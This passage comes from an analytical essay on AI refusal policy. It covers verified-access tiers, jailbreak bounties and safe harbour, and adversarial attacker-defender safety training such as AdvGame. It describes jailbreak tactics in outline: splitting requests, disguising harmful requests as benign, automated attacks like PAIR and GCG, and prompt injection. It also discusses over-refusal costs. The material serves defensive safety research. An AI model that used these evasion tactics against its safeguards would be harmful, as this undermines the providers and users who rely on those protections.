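In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a more general system of verified access. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof users need for each one. In biology, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, protocols for editing genes might require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When a model's answer fell into a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials before showing it.

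The proposal is partly a response to attackers who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. If a model refuses borderline questions by default, these attackers can't get answers through clever wording alone and need a credential.

Wybitul argues that verification can only help when it applies to requests that a provider would otherwise refuse. Users who don't want to verify are no worse off, and safety need not suffer if the checks deter nearly all adversaries. In the running example, that means keeping out at least 87% of criminals, or about 95% if researchers report nothing.

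Requiring credentials for questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who have no problem today. Wybitul estimates that a check on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. But those queries are spread unevenly, so a virologist might face the check every day even though most people would never see it.

The system also has to recognise which answers are restricted. Existing filters could do this, but attackers can sometimes fool a filter that is less capable than the model it monitors. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of the model, so that an attacker who stopped the virology part from activating would lose access to the virology knowledge. Nobody had tested this idea when Wybitul proposed it.

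Linder and colleagues, by contrast, want refusals to depend on what a request would do, because attackers can lie about who they are and why they are asking. Irregular, the company behind the framework, also argues that judging requests by their technical content makes refusals easier to audit and adjust.

A policy based only on credentials can miss useful information in the content of a request. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the study's experts rated the Windows request low-risk and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request riskier, harder to carry out without help and less common.

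But judging each request separately doesn't stop attackers who split their work across requests, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest giving verified users more permissive access in future, so their objection is to unsupported claims about identity rather than to verification. Wybitul's system classifies the content before checking a credential, so the two proposals fit together quite well.

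In the running example, suppose 5% of the ten criminals and half the 1,000 benign users verify. The odds that a sender is a criminal are then 1 to 1,000 in the verified tier and about 1 to 53 in the ordinary tier. Assume for simplicity that nobody reacts to refusals. The provider should answer everyone if helping a criminal does less than about 53 times as much harm as helping a benign user does good, and refuse everyone if it does more than 1,000 times as much. The credential changes the decision only between those limits, where the provider should answer verified users and refuse the rest. The provider has to judge a request's content to know which case applies.

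### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Identity checks link a person's name to everything they ask. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and recommends tools for studying usage without exposing individual conversations. Some benign users will reasonably choose to go without an answer rather than submit a photo of their passport.

Privacy also conflicts with monitoring. Some companies pay for zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might not be fully available on those terms, because it would have less chance to notice misuse. By November, according to its help pages, customers with zero data retention had to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

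In the example, the half of benign users who don't verify still lose a total of 400 a day. Some users can't verify. Wybitul points out that some certificates aren't available in every country, and suggests that staff review those applicants individually. A government can also exclude people. In June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, a US order barred all foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic, from using it or Mythos 5, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. Anthropic suspended both models to comply.

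Mistakes may also affect some users more than others. In August, the design company ZURB reported that several researchers, all outside the US and Europe, had suddenly lost Daybreak Blue. OpenAI called it a technical error and told them to verify again. This is a brief second-hand report about a few people, so it isn't good evidence of a wider pattern.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, worries about the volunteers who maintain free software. Large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work that the strictest tiers require, but they depend on code whose maintainers often can't. To help, OpenAI offers free security scanning, which had reached over 1,000 open-source projects by April. The scanning probably finds many flaws, but a maintainer who works alone still can't apply for Red.

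A verified tier could make things worse for people outside it. Before the tier exists, raising the refusal rate from 80% to 90% as a safety margin means refusing 100 more benign requests a day. Once half of the benign users have moved to the verified tier, the same change means refusing only 50 more. The provider then has less reason to keep the ordinary tier helpful, even though the people left there may be the ones who couldn't verify.

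Criminals can avoid a check by taking over the account of someone who has passed it. OpenAI therefore requires individuals with Daybreak access to use a physical key, and disables sign-in by password, email or text message. A criminal who tricks a user into revealing a password can't sign in with it. But a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

Suppose these precautions raise the loss from verifying from 0.1 to 0.3 per user. With 500 verified benign users, the provider's daily loss rises by 100. The precautions are worth it if they keep out at least two more criminals in every hundred. Security keys don't help if the account's owner is a criminal or sells access to one, so the provider still has to monitor what verified users do.

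### Bounties and safe harbour for researchers

A provider can also pay researchers to report the jailbreaks they find. Suppose the 20 researchers in the example would report their jailbreaks only if paid. With only the ordinary tier, about four succeed each day, and each report is worth 20 to the provider. A bounty of 5 per report would cost the provider about 20 a day and bring in reports worth about 80.

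Offering the same bounty to anonymous strangers could backfire. A criminal might collect the bounty of 5 and still use the jailbreak before the provider fixed it. Success would then be worth 15 instead of 10, which raises the criminals' deterrence threshold from 80% to about 87%. At a refusal rate of 80%, all ten criminals would try again, and those who succeeded would do about 1,000 units of harm a day. The provider should pay only people who have proved who they are, and only after checking that they haven't misused what they found.

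Researchers may also need protection from the provider. A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue people who test a system within agreed rules. In the earlier case, each refusal carries a 10% chance of suspension and the provider refuses 67% of requests. A researcher whose account is worth 50 would expect to gain 3.3 from an attempt but lose 3.3 from the risk of suspension and 1 in effort, so the attempt wouldn't be worth making. A safe harbour removes the risk of suspension for registered researchers but not for criminals.

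In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences, and linked to an announcement about bigger bug bounties. An invitation to one firm gives its staff permission to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't protect an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak by chance. A bounty for ordinary software flaws doesn't necessarily cover jailbreaks either.

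A safe harbour has to cover attacks on the ordinary tier to be useful, since most criminals will attack that tier. Criminals would gain little from registering for it, because it would protect only people who reported what they found under their own names.

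## Training a model on these payoffs

After choosing a refusal policy, a provider has to train the model to follow it, because a language model has no setting for the refusal probability and is far too large for the exact solvers.

### How attacker-defender training works

Ordinary safety training uses a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a model can learn to resist those prompts but remain vulnerable to new ones. In attacker-defender training, a second model keeps writing new attacks. Each model receives a score after every exchange, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another to keep scoring well.

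The scores are the payoffs of the game, so the developer decides what kind of attacker the defender learns to face. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, present a method called AdvGame in which the scores are general-sum. Each round starts from a seed, a plainly worded request that is already labelled harmful or benign:

1. The attacker rewrites the seed into two new prompts. It tries to make a harmful request look innocent, or a benign one look harmful.
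2. A judge, which is a third language model, checks that each prompt is faithful to the seed's original intent. Unfaithful prompts go no further.
3. The defender writes two replies to each remaining prompt. It sees only the prompt, without the seed or its label.
4. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt. For a benign seed, the better reply is the more compliant one. For a harmful seed, it is the better deflection, meaning a reply that offers safe, related information instead of what the seed asked for.
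5. The judge compares the two prompts by the winning reply to each. The attacker's better prompt is the one that drew more compliance on a harmful seed, or more deflection on a benign one. A faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one.
6. Training makes the winning replies and prompts more likely and the losing ones less likely.

Formally, the defender $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

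where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The second term penalises the defender for moving far from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker has an objective of the same form with its own reward. The judge never states $R_{\text{def}}$ as a number. It only picks winners, because language models compare two replies more reliably than they score one.

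The attacker and defender are separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to use as a defender.

### Why the attacker's rewards are swapped

The simplest way to reward the attacker would be to negate the defender's reward, which would make the game zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues instead swap the two classes, so the attacker wants compliance where the defender wants deflection and deflection where the defender wants compliance. The difference shows up when the defender produces gibberish. Here are some invented scores for a harmful seed:

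| Reply | Defender's reward (deflection) | Attacker's reward if negated | Attacker's reward if swapped (compliance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Good deflection | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With negated rewards, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a full answer. It can win by confusing the defender, which is easier than getting harmful help, and the defender then gets little practice against real jailbreaks. With swapped rewards, the attacker gains only from a full answer, which is closer to the payoff of a fraudster, who has no use for gibberish.

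The benign seeds are less realistic, since hardly anyone sends a harmless request hoping to be refused. They represent benign users whose requests look suspicious, and the attacker rewrites the seeds to look as suspicious as possible.

The judge's instructions also set scores for partial answers. On a scale from 0 to 10, a flat refusal of a harmful request gets 3 to 5, a reply that leaks minor practical details gets 6 or 7, and a reply that redirects the user constructively gets 8 to 10. The judge uses the same scale however dangerous the request is. Scoring a reply that leaks minor details above a refusal seems reasonable for shoplifting, but it would be a bad rule for biological weapons.

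### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the plain harmful and benign requests in WildJailbreak. Training took up to 48 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. They compared the results with Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method in which one model plays both roles. The first row uses HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with ready-made jailbreaks added. All figures are percentages.

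| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Compliance with benign requests, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Compliance with benign requests, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |

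Qwen became much harder to jailbreak and lost little helpfulness. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8%. Llama became about as safe, but it stopped complying with nearly three in ten benign WildJailbreak requests it used to answer.

Llama's compliance on XSTest rose over the same training because the two tests measure different mistakes. XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Linux process. WildJailbreak's benign test prompts are built like jailbreaks, such as a harmless request inside an elaborate role-play. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write many convincing prompts of this second kind, so the defender rarely practised answering them. Self-RedTeam showed a similar drop on Llama, which supports that explanation. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding ready-made benign prompts of this kind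 to the training data, but they did not test this.

Fixed prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is, so Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies. AdvGame training reduced PAIR's success rate against Qwen from 45.0% to 7.2%, and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%. GCG, which uses the target's internal calculations to find strings of odd characters, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). AdvGame trains only against readable prompts, and users of a closed model can't see the internal calculations that GCG needs.

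To find out which parts of the method mattered, Paulus and colleagues changed them one at a time on Qwen:

| Version | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| Newest model writes the training examples | 19.9 | 49.5 |

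The full method generates prompts and replies with a running average of each model's recent versions, which keeps training stable. Removing this average hurt results the most. Training the attacker made almost no difference on HarmBench but halved attack success on WildJailbreak.

None of these changes isolates the effect of the swapped rewards. The closest evidence comes from another version that keeps the swapped rewards and separate models but trains on numerical scores, as Self-RedTeam does. Attacks succeeded against it 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. The general-sum payoffs may therefore explain part of the improvement on WildJailbreak, but most of the improvement on HarmBench seems to come from the pairwise judge and the running average.

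### The seed ratio as a prior

The defender in AdvGame learns from the seeds how common harmful requests are. If a prompt could have come from either a harmful or a benign seed, the better reply depends on how often it came from each.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmful seeds. Let $R_h$ be the reward that the defender loses by answering a harmful prompt, and $R_b$ the reward it loses by refusing a benign one. Assume that people don't react to refusals, and that prompts in training look like real ones of the same class. Training then favours refusing the same prompts as the provider's own payoff does when

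$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{R_h}{R_b} \;=\; \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{h}{b},$$

where the right side uses the real share of harmful senders $q$, the harm $h$ and the benefit $b$ from the provider's payoff.

With an even split of seeds and equal rewards, the left side is 1. If one real user in 1,000 means harm, the right side is 1 only when $h$ is 999 times $b$, so an even split makes a strong assumption about harm. The running example has ten criminals for every 1,000 benign users, and answering a criminal does 500 times as much harm as answering a benign user does good. The right side is then 5, and the developer should use five harmful seeds for every benign one. For shoplifting, with a harm of 10 and one thief among 100 askers, the right side is about 0.1, and the developer should use about ten benign seeds for every harmful one.

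No single ratio suits both requests, so a developer would ideally set a separate ratio for each kind of request. The ratio matters most for dual-use requests. When a prompt clearly belongs to one class, the right reply is the same at any ratio, although a model trained on very few examples of a class may learn it badly.

In principle, a developer could change the rewards instead of the seeds, though how well this works depends on the training method. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues give Self-RedTeam's defender one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing only when it should. A harmful answer loses both rewards, while an unnecessary refusal loses only the second, so $R_h$ is twice $R_b$ if the two rewards are equal. Half of their 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are benign. With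 equal rewards, this training setup would match a deployment with one harmful user in 1,000 if the harm from a harmful answer were about 2,000 times the benefit of answering a benign request.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rewards and 15,000 seeds of each class, but rescales the rewards within each group of replies to the same prompt. If a developer multiplied every reward on harmful prompts by 1,000, the rescaling would cancel the change, though the mix of seeds would still affect training.

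In AdvGame the judge only picks winners, so there is no reward scale to adjust. Suppose a share $a$ of the copies of some prompt come from harmful seeds, and the judge prefers a deflection for those and an answer for the rest. The training loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{deflect})}{\pi(\text{answer})} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{deflect})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

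Paulus and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the last factor is a tenth power. At $a = 0.5$ it equals 1, and the model keeps its original behaviour on that prompt. At $a = 0.6$ it is about 58, so a model that used to deflect half the time would deflect 98% of the time. The switch to deflecting happens around $a = 0.5$, however serious the harm. So a developer who considers harmful answers worse than unnecessary refusals has to add harmful seeds or give them more weight in the loss.

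### When the best defender depends on the attacker

Paulus and colleagues argue that the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker. For each prompt, the defender needs only the best reply to that prompt, and the attacker affects only how often the prompt appears. They use this to show that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

The argument works if the defender knows which seed the prompt came from, but the defender sees only the prompt and has to infer whether the seed was harmful or benign. The odds that it was harmful are $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the attacker writes that prompt from a harmful seed divided by the probability that it does so from a benign one. The best reply to a prompt therefore depends on the attacker's strategy. Suppose half the seeds are harmful, and the attacker turns 3% of harmful seeds and 2% of benign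 ones into the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting. Then 60% of the prompts asking that question come from harmful seeds, and the defender should usually deflect. If the attacker swaps the two percentages, only 40% do, and the defender should usually answer.

If only harmful seeds produce a given prompt, the odds are infinite no matter how often the attacker writes it. The claim therefore holds when every prompt reveals its seed's class and anything else about the seed that affects the judge's choice. In an appendix, Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal defender needs to know the seed, while the trained defender must infer it from the prompt.

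The attacker earns its reward by making one class look like the other. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker rewrites a harmful request as a question from someone who studies how online marketplaces handle age limits and wants to know where vendors sell alcohol to minors. The trained model declines and suggests other ways to do the study, although an honest researcher could have sent the same message. The faithfulness check lets such prompts through because an answer would still serve the original harmful purpose.

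### Whose payoffs vary

AdvGame has two classes of request but only one attacker, whose aim is always to fool the defender. The other large training games also lack attackers with different aims, although each varies something different.

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's main reward is the negative of the defender's, with small additional rewards for using the right format and keeping the seed's intent. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender's replies are always safe, but a defender that always refuses can also satisfy this guarantee. The benign seeds are meant to prevent this in practice.

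Self-RedTeam also rules out ambiguous requests by design. The defender's reward for refusing depends on whether a classifier labels the rewritten prompt harmful or benign. The shopkeeper's sentence gets the same label whether it was rewritten from a shopkeeper's seed prompt or a thief's, so the defender never has to weigh the two possibilities against each other.

Because one model plays both roles, a training step that improves the defender also changes the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues found in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that this can weaken the attacks. They froze the original model and trained a small add-on for each role. The resulting attackers had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when each method's attackers faced the other's defenders.

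MAGIC uses two full models, an attacker and a defender, and trains each in turn while holding the other fixed. The attacker is first trained on worked examples of 20 ways to disguise a request, and later combines them in new ways, for example by adding a role-play and then translating the whole prompt into French. The attacker's reward is still the negative of the defender's, plus a term for format.

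In OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against many models, mostly on prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. In a run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

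GPT-Red's payoffs are often general-sum. The attacker gains if it achieves its assigned goal, such as stealing data or deleting a folder, and the defender gains if it finishes the user's task. If the defender abandons the task, both get nothing. In ordinary jailbreaks, which were a smaller part of the training, the attacker tries to get a reply as close as possible to the most harmful one, and the defender tries to avoid this.

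| Method | Models | What the attacker wants | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-RedTeam | One model in both roles | The defender's loss | Class of request |
| MAGIC | Two, trained in turn | The defender's loss | Class of request |
| AdvGame | Two, trained together | To have one class treated as the other | Class of request |
| GPT-Red | One attacker, many defenders | Success at an assigned goal | Goal and defender |

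GPT-Red comes closest to having several types of attacker because its attacker has different goals, but every goal is hostile, and the attacker always prefers success to failure. None of the four methods includes a curious user who gives up easily or a researcher whose success helps the defender. A limited search found no language-model training in which attackers have different payoffs of this sort, though newer work may exist.

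### A precedent in federated learning

Pan and colleagues did train a defence against a distribution of attacker types in 2023, in the federated-learning work that uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game. One type tries to ruin the shared model's accuracy. Another installs a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Each type has its own reward, and training repeats these steps:

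1. Draw a batch of attacker types from the prior.
2. For each type, adjust a copy of the current defence to that type.
3. Train each type's attack until it is close to a best response to the adjusted defence.
4. Adjust each copy again, this time to the improved attack.
5. Average the copies to get the new starting defence.

When tested on images against a mix of both attack types, the resulting defence kept the model accurate on ordinary inputs and made the backdoor much less effective, while a standard combination of defences failed at both. The follow-up *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) also gives each attacker type its own rewards.

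Pan and colleagues assume that every type is strictly opposed to the defender, so whatever helps an attacker hurts the defender. This excludes a researcher who reports a jailbreak. It also makes the training much easier. If $\theta$ stands for the defender's adjustable numbers and $\phi$ for the attacker's, a small change in $\theta$ alters the defender's payoff $U_D$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dU_D}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial U_D}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial U_D}{\partial \phi}\cdot\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}.$$

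The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect of the attacker's reaction. At a best response, small changes in $\phi$ don't affect the attacker's payoff. If the two players are strictly opposed, these changes don't affect the defender's payoff either, so the second term is zero.

In a general-sum jailbreak game, the second term includes deterrence, which makes an 80% refusal rate best in the running example. AdvGame's training omits this term because each update treats the attacker's current prompts as fixed. Its attacker also loses nothing by trying and can't choose not to attack. If all the criminals always attacked, such a method would teach the model to refuse everybody under the example's payoffs.

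A developer could draw an attacker type along with each seed, penalize the attacker for each attempt, and allow it to send nothing. The defender would have to learn more slowly than the attackers, so that each update reflected how they had reacted to the last one. The attackers would also need to give up gradually as refusals increased. If they all stopped at exactly 80%, a model that refused 70% of the time would get no training signal that refusing slightly more often led towards a much better policy.

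Researchers are an awkward type of attacker to include in training. If the defender earned a reward whenever a researcher's jailbreak succeeded, it would learn to answer prompts that looked like a researcher's, and criminals could imitate those prompts. It seems safer to handle researchers through bounties and verified access, and to train the model only against attackers whose success does harm.

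### Checking a trained model

Choosing a model by attack success rate alone can favour one that refuses too many benign requests. Wen and colleagues trained one version of their defender on plain harmful requests, without an attacker. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded against this version 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it complied with only 49.6% of the benign WildJailbreak requests, while the full method complied with 96.8%.

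The provider's payoff can include both rates. If 1% of requests are attacks and WildJailbreak's prompts are typical, AdvGame adds about nine refusals of benign requests for each harmful answer it prevents on Qwen, and about 55 on Llama. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the numbers rise to about 92 and 550. The real numbers are probably lower, because ordinary benign requests rarely look like jailbreaks. On XSTest, Llama refused fewer benign requests after training than before.

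A developer should therefore report refusals separately for different groups of benign users. A novelist who writes long role-plays may get many more refusals than a programmer with a question about Linux, and an average would not show this difference. Security staff should also be counted as a separate group, since their legitimate requests often resemble attacks.

Attack success should also be measured separately for each type of attacker, using the methods that type would use. A curious user might copy a prompt from a forum, while a criminal might refine one over many attempts. After AdvGame training, PAIR's automatic rewriting succeeded against Llama 9.1% of the time, but prompts from a collection of jailbreaks shared online still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. The two tests use different harmful requests, so their success rates are only roughly comparable.

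In the running example, criminals give up when an attempt succeeds less than 20% of the time. The trained Llama would not deter them, because they can copy prompts that succeed 42% of the time. A developer who tested it only with PAIR would wrongly conclude that it does. The success rate for each type of attacker should come from the attack with the highest net payoff for that type. Successes by researchers who report what they find should be counted separately, because adding them to the criminals' successes would count a benefit as a harm.

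Dual-use requests need a separate test in which benign and harmful senders use exactly the same words. The model can't treat the two groups differently in this test, so the developer should report a single refusal rate and compare it with the rate derived from the game. A low refusal rate for benign users and a high one for attackers on other prompts are little evidence of how the model will treat a benign user who sends a dual-use request.

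All these figures should come from the same test set and judge. For the original Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 27.8%, Paulus and colleagues report 31.6%, and Wen and colleagues report 36.3%. Differences that large could easily change which of two trained models looks safer.
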